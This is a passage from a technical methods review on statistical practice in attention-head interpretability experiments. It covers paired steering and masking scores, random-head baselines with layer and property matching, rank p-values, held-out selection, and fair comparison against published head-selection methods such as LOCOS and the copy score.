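These sample sizes assume that the pairs are independent. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 needle tests per model, but with only three different needles, so the tests provide less information than 600 unrelated ones would. Miller recommends grouping related items into clusters and accounting for the correlation within each cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this made the standard error about three times as large.

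Pairing also does not reduce the randomness of sampled answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 if the experimenter also averages over many answers to each problem. Head experiments can often avoid this noise by reading the probability of the answer from a single run of the model.

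### Steering the same heads two ways

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) built two paired scores for heads that attend to images. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B and tested 12 sets of 100 heads, each chosen for its attention to the image region a question was about.

The first score tests whether the heads can steer the answer. Gandikota and Bau had already forced such heads to attend to a chosen comic panel, and the model's answer then matched that panel 83.1 percent of the time (chance was 16.7 percent), according to another language model acting as judge. Kadir and Sonntag kept the intervention but dropped the judge. Their test images are two-by-two grids of photographs, and each of the four answer letters belongs to one cell. Let $c$ be the correct letter, $d$ a randomly chosen wrong one, and $\rho(o)$ the cell that belongs to letter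 $o$. The operation $\text{do}(S, r)$ acts on the attention scores of the heads in $S$ before the softmax: it adds 10,000 for the tokens of region $r$ and subtracts 10,000 for the rest of the image. The Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score is

$$\text{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid \text{do}(S, \rho(c))) - P(c \mid \text{do}(S, \rho(d)))\big],$$

where $P$ is the probability of a letter, rescaled so that the four letters sum to one. If steering towards the correct cell gives $c$ a probability of 0.60 and steering towards the wrong cell gives it 0.45, the item contributes 0.15.

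Both terms use the same image, question, letter order, heads and steering strength. Any bias the model already had toward $c$ therefore cancels, and so does any side effect that doesn't depend on the direction of steering. Such side effects are probably large. A bonus of 10,000 is far larger than ordinary attention scores, so in both runs the steered heads stop attending to the text as well as to the other cells.

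The cancellation is exact only if the side effect changes both probabilities by the same amount. Damage that pulls the probability of every answer towards 25 percent shrinks both terms and their difference. CERS also keeps every effect that depends on direction, even effects unrelated to what the heads normally do. Almost any head that attends to a single cell may pass on something about that cell, and random sets of heads steered the model just as well as the selected ones.

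### Masking the same heads on two images

A head can be able to move the answer without the model relying on it. To test reliance, Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads in $S$ from attending to any image token. The model had to choose among four names for the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. The matched image showed the target, and the mismatched image showed something that was not among the four options. With $P_0$ for the intact model and $P_S$ for the masked one, the Necessity Contrast Score is

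$$\text{NCS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_0(c \mid \text{match}) - P_S(c \mid \text{match})\big) - \big(P_0(c \mid \text{mismatch}) - P_S(c \mid \text{mismatch})\big)\big].$$

Each inner bracket is a drop in probability, so the item's baseline cancels. Subtracting the second drop from the first should also cancel general damage from the masking.

In practice, subtracting the mismatched drop cancelled almost nothing. The intact model gave the correct letter a probability of 0.995 on matched images and 0.217 on mismatched ones, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The mismatched images did not contain the answer, so there was little performance to lose on them, and their mean drop was within 0.013 of zero for all 12 sets of heads. For the set with the highest score, the matched drop was 0.112 and the mismatched drop was $-0.013$, which gives an NCS of 0.125. The contrast was therefore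 just the plain drop plus noise, and its confidence interval was wider than the plain drop's by a median factor of 2.2.

The variance formula explains the widening. Masking changed individual mismatched items by 0.14 to 0.21 on average in the eight sets where the effect was largest, but the rises and falls balanced out. For the set with an NCS of 0.125, the published intervals imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between the two arms, and subtraction would have needed a correlation of at least about 0.7 to reduce the noise.

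A variant replaced the mismatched arm with a question that the model could answer from the text alone, shown next to an irrelevant photograph, so the control score was now high enough to fall. Masking the image from the best set of heads changed the control score by less than 0.00001, while masking the text from the same heads lowered it by 0.645. This is evidence that cutting these heads off from the image does not cause general damage, because the text masking shows that the control score can respond to damage. However, because the control drop was effectively zero, the contrast again equaled the plain drop.

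### Hiding one region or another

The version that does cancel damage within each item returns to the two-by-two grid. It hides one cell at a time from the selected heads:

$$\text{NCS}_{\text{grid}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid \text{hide}(S, \rho(d))) - P(c \mid \text{hide}(S, \rho(c)))\big].$$

The image and the question are the same in both terms, and each mask covers 49 image tokens. If removing 49 tokens from these heads' input disturbs the model regardless of what the tokens show, that disturbance cancels, leaving the extra harm from hiding the cell that holds the answer.

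Accuracy can change in both conditions here. The intact model answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. It got 99 percent right when Kadir and Sonntag grayed out an irrelevant cell, and 25 percent when they grayed out the target. Graying out cells for the whole model gives the maximum score, 0.716. Eight of the 12 sets of heads scored between 0.18 and 0.38, or 25 to 53 percent of that maximum. The heads in these eight sets were chosen by their attention from the question or answer words to the target region. The other four sets, chosen by attention from the last token of the prompt, scored at most 0.007.

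All three wrong options named objects that appeared nowhere in the grid. If one had named the object in cell $\rho(d)$, hiding that cell would have weakened a competing answer, and $P(c)$ could have risen for that reason alone.

The same idea applies to text. Some models in *Memory as a cache* store a text in separate blocks, and an experimenter can delete one block without moving the others. Accuracy ranged from 3 to 82 percent across conditions, and deleting the block with the needle cut it to at most 0.3 percent. Deleting a neighboring block changed accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points. That experiment removes text from the whole model. A study of retrieval heads could instead mask the needle from the selected heads in one run and mask an equally long distractor passage from the same heads in the other.

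### When one arm is at a limit

The mismatched arm of NCS failed because it was already at chance, and contrasts between tasks can fail in the same way. Huang tested whether the top heads were specific to copying by subtracting their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. Arithmetic accuracy was already at its floor, but the heads still had an effect of about 0.27 nats on arithmetic log-probability, compared with 0.412 on copying. The difference of 0.139 nats shrank to 0.056 in a larger rerun. Even a stable difference would have been hard to attribute to the task alone, because copying and arithmetic also differ in wording, answer format and how well the model does them.

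A limit in one arm can also create a false contrast. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on refusals, for example, only one of the two groups of requests had room to change. Reporting each arm's baseline and change, along with the difference between arms, exposes both problems.

### Items that give away their answers

An item leaks if the model can answer it without the evidence under study. A leak that affects both conditions equally may cancel in the difference between them, but it shrinks the measurable effect of an intervention, because the model can still answer when the evidence is removed. A leak in only one condition biases the result directly.

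Kadir and Sonntag audited items from eight image benchmarks before using them, with no intervention on the heads. An oracle run names the correct cell in the prompt, so the model should score close to 1. A floor run shows a blank image, and the score should fall to 0.25. The mismatched images of NCS provide another floor. Five of the eight benchmarks illustrate the range:

| Benchmark | Oracle run, grid items | Blank image, grid items | Mismatched image, single-image items |
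|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| CountBenchQA | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| MathVista | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| CV-Bench | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| SpatialRGPT | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

SpatialRGPT's oracle score was low because its items were broken. The markers that its questions refer to were lost when the images were pasted into a grid. Naming the right cell did not help the model, so steering heads towards that cell was unlikely to help either. On MathVista, a set of math problems with diagrams, the model got 73 percent right with the wrong picture in the single-image format, although the blank-image column shows no problem. A floor run therefore rules out this problem only for the format it was run on. In another grid format, the model scored 85 percent on 40 MathVista items with a gray image and 82.5 percent with the real one.

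Some of the leaks came from uneven answer distributions. The correct answer was "1" for about 80 percent of the CV-Bench items, so a model can often answer correctly without using the image. Other leaks came from duplicate or nearly synonymous options, and a search for repeated labels can catch some of these. Kadir and Sonntag removed every class that shared its name with another to make a cleaner set of ImageNet grids. The style of distractor images can also reveal the answer, even when their content does not. For the benchmarks where this was a risk, all four cells showed the same photograph with different answer text printed on it.

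Needle tests allow the same checks. Removing the needle gives a floor run, and quoting it directly before the question gives an oracle run. If the model still answers correctly without the needle, it may be guessing from the wording or recalling the fact from training.

### Filtering for correct answers

Many studies keep only the items that the intact model answers correctly, because an ablation cannot remove an ability the model lacks. The share of items kept depends on the task. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) kept 90 to 98 percent of its pairs on two tasks, completing sentences with the right name and choosing a pronoun, but only 57 to 77 percent on a task about which number is greater. Its results for the greater-than task therefore describe the easier part of that task. Kadir and Sonntag kept 239 of 248 items with their cleaner grids.

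Filtering can also create a misleading drop in accuracy. Suppose the intact model gets 60 of 100 items right, and an ablation turns 6 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. Accuracy on all 100 items stays at 60 percent. Among the 60 items that pass the filter, it falls from 100 to 90 percent, because the filter removes every item that could have improved. If the model samples its answers at random, the drop can appear even without an ablation. Among items the model gets right 60 percent of the time, those that pass the filter were all correct in the filtering run, but only about 60 percent of them will be correct in the next run.

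The danger is smaller when the filter applies only to the choice of heads. Gema and colleagues needed correct answers to compute their scores, but they measured the effect of ablation on 800 separate trials, where the intact model averaged only 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the right answer. If the ablation test has to use filtered items, the experimenter can choose them using a separate run of the intact model, use the same items for both the selected and the random heads, and report the results for all items alongside the filtered results.

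## Random heads as a baseline

A paired item compares two conditions for the same heads. It doesn't show whether other heads would have produced the same difference. To find out, an experimenter can repeat the whole measurement on heads chosen at random:

1. Fix the selected set $S$ and its size $k$.
2. Draw $R$ random sets of $k$ heads each.
3. Apply the same intervention to every random set, with the same items, token positions and outcome measure.
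4. Find where the result for $S$ falls among the $R$ results.

The number of heads, $k$, has to be chosen first because trying several sizes and reporting the best one is another way of selecting a favorable result. Kadir and Sonntag tried six sizes, from 20 to 160 heads, and drew new random sets for each. With one method of choosing heads, the necessity score (the harm from hiding the image from the chosen heads) was 0.036 at 20 heads, 0.204 at 140 and 0.160 at 160. This score was higher than that of every random set at every size, so the conclusion did not depend on $k$.

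In the last step, it is easy to confuse the spread of the random sets' scores with the uncertainty about their average. One of Kadir and Sonntag's head sets had a steering score of 0.173, meaning that the answer tended to follow the part of the image they forced the heads to attend to. Two of its 20 random sets scored at least as high. The random sets averaged $-0.086$, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The 95 percent interval for that average, from $-0.176$ to $0.003$, makes the selected set look clearly better, but it describes only the uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the number of draws grows.

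### What the random sets should have in common with the selected set

The rule for drawing the random sets determines which rival explanations they can remove. Three rules cover most needs:

| Baseline | What a random set shares with the selected set | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer | Number of heads | Removing this many heads anywhere does the same |
| Layer-matched | Number of heads in each layer | Heads in these layers matter more, whatever they do |
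| Layer- and property-matched | The same, plus similar values of a property such as attention mass | Heads with a lot of this property matter more |

Attention mass is the share of a head's attention that goes to a given kind of token, such as image tokens.

Even the simplest of these baselines can overturn a conclusion. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences such as AAABAAA to complete and looked for heads whose activity resembled human brain recordings on the same task. Many of these heads attended mainly to the odd item out, here the B. Removing the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best fitted this "novelty" profile lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent. Removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50 percent, so the novelty heads mattered less than average, although the 8-point loss alone would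 have suggested that they help with the task. The same pattern held across 17 models, where removing 30 percent of the heads left accuracy 14 points higher on average if they were novelty heads than if they were random ones. Pinier and colleagues matched the random sets only in size, so part of this gap may come from which layers the novelty heads are in.

Drawing random heads from the same layers as the tested heads is especially important in models whose layers differ in kind. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, models had to count the records scattered through a long text. Removing the top retrieval heads at the position where the model answers changed the count by 54.5 percent of the true number in Qwen3-8B and by 24.7 percent in Gemma-4-E4B. Removing layer-matched random heads changed it by 4.0 and 6.0 percent. The Gemma heads all came from layers with global attention,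 where heads can attend to the whole text. Heads in Gemma's other layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so random heads drawn from any layer would have included many that could not reach most of the records.

A layer-matched control supports the claim that the selected heads matter more than other heads in the same layers, but not that they matter more than heads in other layers. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained the same small model six times, from different random starting points, to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In one copy, removing four selected heads from the last two layers lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 27.3 percent, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 51.8 percent. But removing four first-layer heads that Xu had identified in a different copy lowered accuracy to 25.1 percent. The layer-matched control could not have revealed these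 heads because it sampled only from the last two layers, and on its own it would make the selected heads look like the model's mechanism for the task.

Kadir and Sonntag also matched random heads on image attention. They measured each head's attention to image tokens on 200 unrelated images and sorted the heads into five equal groups. They then replaced each selected head with a random one from the same layer and, where possible, the same group. Every necessity effect that had stood out against layer-matched sets also stood out against these. But the matching was only approximate. The selected sets had three to six times as much image attention as layer-matched random sets, and when a group had no heads left in a layer, the replacement came from the nearest group. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also tested directly whether high image attention could explain the effects, by masking the 100 heads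 with the most image attention in the whole model. This gave a necessity score of $-0.002$, compared with 0.126 for the best selected set.

For ablation, it is also sensible to match heads on the size of the vector they write, since deleting a large vector may disturb the model more than deleting a small one. Matching too closely can hide a real effect. If retrieval heads are defined as heads that attend to the needle, random sets matched on that attention will consist largely of other retrieval heads, and the comparison will show no difference even when the claim is true.

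### Keeping the selected heads out of the draws

A random set that contains some of the selected heads will show part of their effect. Layer-matching makes this overlap more likely. If $c$ of the $n$ heads in a layer are selected, a random draw of $c$ heads from that layer contains $c^2/n$ of them on average. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. Three of Huang's five heads were in the first layer, and the other two were each the only selected head in their layer. If selected heads had not been excluded from the draw, a layer-matched set would have contained 0.92 of the five on average.

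Huang excluded the selected heads from the layer-matched draws, which had an average effect of 0.051 nats. Including them would have raised that average to about 0.12. The any-layer draws came from all 144 heads, including the selected ones, and averaged 0.029 nats. The five selected heads averaged 0.412 nats each and account for about half of the any-layer average, which would be about 0.015 without them.

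On DistilGPT2, including the selected heads in the any-layer baseline reversed the order of the two baselines. The any-layer average was 0.080 nats and the layer-matched average 0.054, which suggests that the selected heads were in unimportant layers. Without the five selected heads, the any-layer average falls to about 0.042. Huang's main conclusion holds either way because the selected heads' effect is so large, but a baseline that includes them could hide a smaller effect.

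Exclusion causes a problem of its own when the selected set is a large part of the model. Suppose the selected heads are more important than the average head by an amount $d$, purely by luck. The remaining heads must then be less important than average, by

$$\frac{k}{N-k}\,d,$$

where $N$ is the number of heads in the model. For Huang's 5 heads out of 144, this adds 4 percent to the apparent difference. For 512 heads out of 1,920, it adds 36 percent.

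Those larger numbers come from *Thought Anchors*, where Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied "receiver" heads, which concentrate their attention on a few sentences of a model's written reasoning. They removed the top receiver heads from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared the result with removing other heads from the same layers. At 512 heads, some late layers had too few unselected heads to serve as controls, so they used the lowest-scoring heads in those layers instead. If 24 of a layer's 40 heads are receiver heads, for example, the control takes the 24 lowest scorers, 8 of which are also receiver heads.

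Removing the 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy on math problems from 64.1 to 27.7 percent, while removing the controls lowered it to 37.3 percent ($p = 0.02$). With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 48.8 and 52.7 percent, respectively, with wide intervals. The difference was therefore clear only at 512 heads, where the controls were no longer fully random. The overlap should have made the difference smaller, since some of the same heads were removed in both conditions. Using the lowest scorers as controls may have made it larger, because this compares the two extremes. It is impossible to tell which effect was stronger. Choosing a smaller $k$ or drawing controls from a band of neighboring layers would avoid both.

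### How many draws

Let $b$ be the number of random sets that score at least as high as $S$. The rank p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

If the selection had nothing to do with the effect, $S$ would be about equally likely to take any of the $R+1$ places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability about $1/(R+1)$. The added 1s count $S$ itself as one of the sets. They also prevent a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws could justify.

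The formula puts a floor under the p-value. With 20 draws, a set that beats every control gets $1/21 = 0.048$, however large its lead. This is just low enough for a single test at the 5 percent level, but Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets and had to correct for that. They used Holm's method, which multiplies the lowest of the 12 p-values by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Under this correction, the best that any set can achieve is:

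| Random draws | Lowest possible p-value | Lowest after correcting for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.12 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.012 |

Running $m$ tests at level $\alpha$ requires at least $m/\alpha - 1$ draws, which is 239 for 12 tests at 5 percent. Kadir and Sonntag reran their two strongest sets with 250 draws each. Both sets beat all 250, so each had an adjusted p-value of $12/251 = 0.048$. The second would have been $11/251 = 0.044$, but the method raises it to match the first. Five other sets had beaten all 20 of their controls on necessity but did not pass the correction. No set could have passed with only 20 draws, so this is not evidence against them.

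A low rank p-value does not imply a large effect. On a second set of images, one head set had a necessity score of only 0.001 out of a possible 0.716, yet it beat all 100 of its random sets because their scores were clustered even more tightly around zero. The p-value is also one-sided. One selected set had a steering score of $-0.303$, lower than all 20 of its controls, which gives a p-value of 1.0. Forcing those heads to attend to one part of the image pushed the answer away from that part, an unusual effect that a two-sided test would have flagged.

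Many studies still use a single random set. According to Kadir and Sonntag, Gandikota and Bau compared their gaze heads with one draw of 100 heads from layers 20 to 35. Kadir and Sonntag made 240 layer-matched draws of their own, with steering scores from $-0.34$ to $+0.84$. With only one of these draws as the baseline, the same selected heads could look far better or far worse than random.

Xu ran into this with Pythia 1B, on a task of continuing a repeated pattern. Removing one layer-matched random set of heads raised accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 percent. Across eight more draws, accuracy averaged 8.02 percent and ranged from 0.65 to 28.30 percent. Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But one draw cannot show whether the effect is usually small. A first draw near 4 percent would have suggested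 that it was, although another draw from the same distribution cut accuracy to 0.65 percent, nearly as low as removing the selected heads did.

A single draw also makes one of Xu's other results hard to interpret. In OLMoE, removing four selected heads lowered accuracy from 4.80 percent to zero, but removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30 percent, nearly three quarters of the effect. Xu suggests that those layers contain many heads with related functions, but the draw may also have been unlucky. When Xu later made nine random draws to match a larger selected set in this model, accuracy never fell below 3.85 percent. The sets differed in size, so this comparison is not conclusive, but repeating the four-head draw a few dozen times would settle the question.

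Adding test items cannot make up for drawing too few random sets of heads. On a suite of 11 image tasks, a set of 20 selected heads had a steering score of 0.139, compared with 0.102 for one layer-matched random set. With 880 items, Kadir and Sonntag estimated the difference to be between 0.025 and 0.049, with a p-value below one in a billion. This is strong evidence that the selected set steers better than that random set, but almost no evidence about how it compares with random sets in general, because the comparison included only one.

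### Choosing heads on one half of the data and testing on the other

Random sets protect against chance only if the selected heads are compared with them on inputs that weren't used for the selection. In the earlier example of 1,000 heads whose scores are pure noise, the top 50 average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. In the same units, the average of 50 random heads has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{50} = 0.14$. On the inputs used for the selection, the selected set would therefore score about 15 standard deviations of these random-set averages above the controls, even though no head has any effect. On fresh inputs, it would do no better than the controls.

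The remedy is to choose the heads on one part of the data and compare them with random sets on the rest. Huang divided 200 copying examples into two halves before computing any effects, picked the five heads with the largest effects in the first half, and measured them again in the second:

| Heads removed | Average loss per head, in nats | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95 percent interval) |
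| Random, any layer | 0.029 | $-0.033$ to 0.113 (middle 90 percent of draws) |
| Random, layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90 percent of draws) |

None of the 1,000 any-layer draws or the 1,000 layer-matched draws reached 0.412, so the p-value was $1/1001$ in both comparisons. A rerun with 500 examples and a replication on DistilGPT2 gave the same p-values.

This result was close to guaranteed, however, because Huang chose the heads by the same measure used as the outcome, and the rankings from the two halves were nearly identical. With a ranking that stable, the top five heads will have a larger effect than nearly any other five, so the p-value adds little. The effect size is more informative, since removing one of the selected heads has about eight times the effect, on average, of removing another head from the same layers.

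The comparison with random heads is a harder test when the selection score and the outcome are different measurements. Kadir and Sonntag chose heads by where they attended in comic strips and one collection of photographs, then measured what happened to the model's answers on images from another collection. A head could rank high on the selection score without affecting the answers, and several of the selected sets had no effect. Using different images also protects against more than splitting one set of examples does, because two halves of the same data share templates and quirks. A head that responds to a quirk will do well in both halves.

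Splitting the data can show how much sampling noise affects a score, but not whether the score was a sensible choice. When Kadir and Sonntag computed the same score on two halves of their selection data, the two lists of the top 100 heads shared 96 to 99 heads. When they instead changed the token positions from which they measured attention, a median of only 49 heads stayed on the list, even though each list was almost free of sampling noise.

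### Removing heads together or one at a time

Huang's random sets required no extra runs of the model. The experiment had already measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads alone, and each draw averaged five of those measurements. Only 10,164 layer-matched sets are possible, so the same method could have covered them all. The 0.412 nats figure is also an average over heads removed one at a time. Huang never removed the five heads together, and the average is weak evidence of what effect that would have.

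The joint effect can be much larger than the single effects suggest. In one copy of Xu's small model, the selected set consisted of four heads in the first layer, and the intact model recalled the code word 84.3 percent of the time:

| Heads removed | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Head 3 | 83.1 |
| Head 6 | 80.7 |
| Head 14 | 77.2 |
| Head 15 | 59.6 |
| All four | 15.1 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7 |
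| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9 |

The four single losses add up to 36.6 percentage points, but the joint loss was 69.2, probably because the heads are redundant. If two heads carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, it loses the ability only when both are removed. An experimenter who tested these heads one at a time would have dismissed at least two of the four.

The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum when heads work in sequence. When a model continues a repeated phrase, previous-token heads typically prepare information for induction heads. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads find what followed last time. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed three induction heads and accuracy fell from 4.05 to 0.25 percent. Removing eight previous-token heads instead, with no overlap between the two sets, reduced it to zero.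 The two losses add up to 7.85 points, but removing both sets together could lower accuracy by at most 4.05 points.

Two methods of selecting heads can perform about equally well on single heads and still differ on groups. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, an image model that can mistake a photograph of a cat for a goose if "goose" is written on it. They looked for heads that read such text, so that suppressing them would make the model more accurate. In one version of CLIP, two rankings of the heads correlated about equally well with the benefit of suppressing each head alone, with rank correlations of 0.350 and 0.340. Suppressing the groups chosen by these rankings raised accuracy by 15.3 and 17.6 points respectively. Some of that gap may come from a difference in group size, but the single-head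 correlations would have led an experimenter to expect no gap, or a slight one in the other direction.

A claim about a set of heads requires ablating all the heads in that set together, and doing the same for every random set it is compared with. This takes one pass through the test items per set. An average of single-head effects would miss most of the damage from removing many random heads at once. In Pinier and colleagues' experiment, removing 800 random heads lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, far more than anyone would predict from removing them one at a time. Measuring single-head effects is still a way to screen a model with little compute.

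### Steering and necessity against random sets

Kadir and Sonntag removed or redirected their heads jointly throughout, and their two tests led to opposite conclusions about the same heads.

On steering, none of the 12 selected sets stood out from its layer-matched controls, with p-values from 0.14 to 1.0. The set with the highest necessity score had a steering score of 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147. A repeat on new images with 100 random sets per selected set gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.99. Four of the 12 beat all 20 controls that were also matched on image attention, but a p-value of 0.048 is not significant after correction for 12 tests. The random sets for a given selected set all came from the same layers, yet their steering scores differed by up to 1.1. Their attention to the image explained only about 3 percent of this variation, so some property of the individual heads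 other than layer and image attention must matter for steering.

Selected and random heads may both steer because the steering is so strong. With the default bonus of 10,000, a steered head puts practically all its attention on the chosen part of the image, whatever it would normally attend to, which erases the difference in attention between selected and random heads. In a small pilot, Kadir and Sonntag used a bonus of only 3, which multiplies the weight on the chosen region by about 20 relative to the text. Two selected sets scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged $-0.103$ and $0.204$, and each selected set beat all five of its controls. Five draws cannot give a p-value below 0.17, so Kadir and Sonntag treat this as a hint and limit their negative result to the default strength. A follow-up would need many more draws at a strength fixed in advance, because choosing the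 strength that best separates the sets is another form of selection.

The evidence that the two strongest sets are necessary is much firmer. Both consist of heads that attended from the words of a question such as "Find the truck" to the right part of the image. They scored 0.116 and 0.126, while their 250 random sets averaged 0.002 and $-0.001$, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The selected sets were therefore 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above their controls. The heads were selected using a different measurement on different images, because selecting and testing on the same data can produce a gap like this from pure noise. The number of heads does not explain the gap either, since hiding the image from 400 random heads lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.010, compared with 0.112 for 100 selected heads.

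The effect also appeared in two other Qwen models, at 0.054 and 0.029, and exceeded all 20 random sets in both. In five further models, Kadir and Sonntag tested five selected sets per model against one random draw each, and the selected set won all 25 comparisons. These wins are weaker evidence than 25 independent ones would be, because sets chosen by similar scores in the same model tend to share many heads. Counting each model once leaves five wins out of five, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time.

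## Published methods as baselines

A score that beats random heads has picked up some signal, but an older score may pick up the same signal just as well. To show that a new score adds something, an experimenter has to run it against a published method. Gandikota and Bau did this with their gaze heads, which they steered towards one panel of a comic strip. They put two older selection methods through the same intervention. One picks "Image Heads", which attend to the image much more than other heads in their layer do. The other picks "Localization Heads", which attend strongly to a small area of the image. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the chosen panel:

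| Heads steered | Gaze heads | Image Heads | Localization Heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

With 100 heads, all three methods did much better than random heads, so a paper with only a random baseline could have presented any of them as a discovery. Gaze heads beat random heads by 68.5 points but beat Image Heads by only 14.1. The case for the gaze score is stronger at 10 heads, where Image Heads did no better than random heads.

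### Terms of a fair comparison

Each method should get the same number of heads $k$, the same intervention and the same held-out items. Trying several values of $k$ also helps, because a single value may suit one method. Here all three methods peaked at 100 heads, so reporting the result for 100 did not favor the gaze score.

A comparison favors the new method if it uses only the data and task that method was designed for. Researchers can correct for this by running the older method twice, choosing heads once on the data it was made for and once on the new data. Gandikota and Bau ran the older methods only on comic strips, which may have hurt Localization Heads. They averaged each head's attention over questions about all six panels before measuring how concentrated it was. If a head's attention shifts to whichever panel the question is about, it looks spread out in that average, so the method's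 selection rule tends to reject heads that would be good to steer. They also kept a filter that the original researchers had written for a different model, LLaVA.

Tuning effort is harder to equalize. The accuracy of gaze heads ranged from 64.7 to 83.1 percent across five wordings of the question, and the comparison with the older methods used the wording that gave 83.1. Gandikota and Bau tried the other wordings only on gaze heads and random heads, so the older methods might have lost just as much, but the 18.4-point range is wider than the 14-point lead. Some methods also need far more computation than others. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) trains a gate for every head on the task itself, to separate heads that help from heads that interfere or do nothing. If such a method beat a score computed from a few runs of the model, part of its lead could come from the training.

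Two methods tested in separate papers usually can't be compared. Gandikota and Bau tested gaze heads by steering, with a language model judging the answers, while another group tested "visual retrieval heads" by masking. Kadir and Sonntag tested both kinds of heads with both steering and masking. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two methods shared only two of their top 20 heads. The gaze method's own settings produced no measurable necessity effect under masking, so that test alone would have made the method look ineffective.

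### LOCOS against the copy score

Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), from Gema, Alex and Minervini, ranks heads by how much they write towards the correct answer when they read from the needle. The main competing method is Wu and colleagues' copy score, which measures literal copying from the needle. Gema and colleagues followed most of the rules above. They removed the same number of heads in the same way for each method, tested on 800 trials that were not used to select heads, and ran the copy score on both the ordinary needle test and the non-literal benchmark.

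Their outcome measure was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the output and the correct answer share in the same order, and divides its length by that of the correct answer. On Qwen3-8B the results were:

| Heads removed | LOCOS | Copy score, heads chosen on the ordinary test | Copy score, heads chosen on the non-literal benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
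| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402 at every size. The copy score therefore passes the random-head test at 50 heads when it uses its own data, but removing the heads selected by LOCOS still does far more damage.

Each version of the copy score rules out a different explanation for its weaker result. The version chosen on the non-literal benchmark uses the same kind of data as LOCOS, so the choice of data cannot explain the gap between 0.337 and 0.000. But the copy score hardly works on that data, because the attended token rarely matches the answer, so a weak result there would by itself be weak evidence about the method. The version chosen on the ordinary test uses the data the copy score was designed for. It did better, as expected, but still left most of the model's performance intact.

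Sampling noise is too small to explain the gap at 50 heads. An average of 0.401 on a 0-to-1 scale over 800 independent trials has a standard error of at most 0.017. The apparent improvement to 0.428 after removing five heads could be noise. Gema and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the copy score picked irrelevant heads, but an unchanged score would support that conclusion equally well.

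A model that had stopped producing sensible text would also score a ROUGE-L of 0.000, so Gema and colleagues tested the same ablation on questions answered from memory. The result for five heads is useful because it is well above zero, and LOCOS already leads.

### Replacing written content with attention

LOCOS differs from the copy score in two ways. It measures what a head writes instead of where it attends, and it combines the measurements by comparing the needle with an equally long stretch of the other text. Either change could explain the better results. To separate them, Gema and colleagues used a variant that keeps the comparison but uses attention weights instead of written content.

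On Qwen3-8B, removing the variant's top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L to 0.148, compared with 0.337 for the copy score on the same benchmark. More than half of LOCOS's lead over the copy score can therefore be achieved without looking at what the heads write. The exact share is uncertain because ROUGE-L had already reached its floor with LOCOS, which would hide any further advantage.

The results varied across the six models:

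| Model | More damaging heads |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LOCOS (0.000 against 0.148 at 50 heads) |
| Qwen3-32B | LOCOS (0.077 against 0.346 at 50 heads) |
| Gemma-3-12B | LOCOS |
| Qwen3-14B | About equal |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | About equal |
| Gemma-3-27B | Attention variant (0.118 against 0.369 at 20 heads) |

If the two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least three of the four decided comparisons about 31 percent of the time, so the count is weak evidence that written content helps in general. Gema and colleagues argue instead that written content makes the method more reliable. LOCOS caused a severe collapse in all six models, while the variant left Qwen3-32B with much of its ability. This reading is reasonable but depends heavily on one model.

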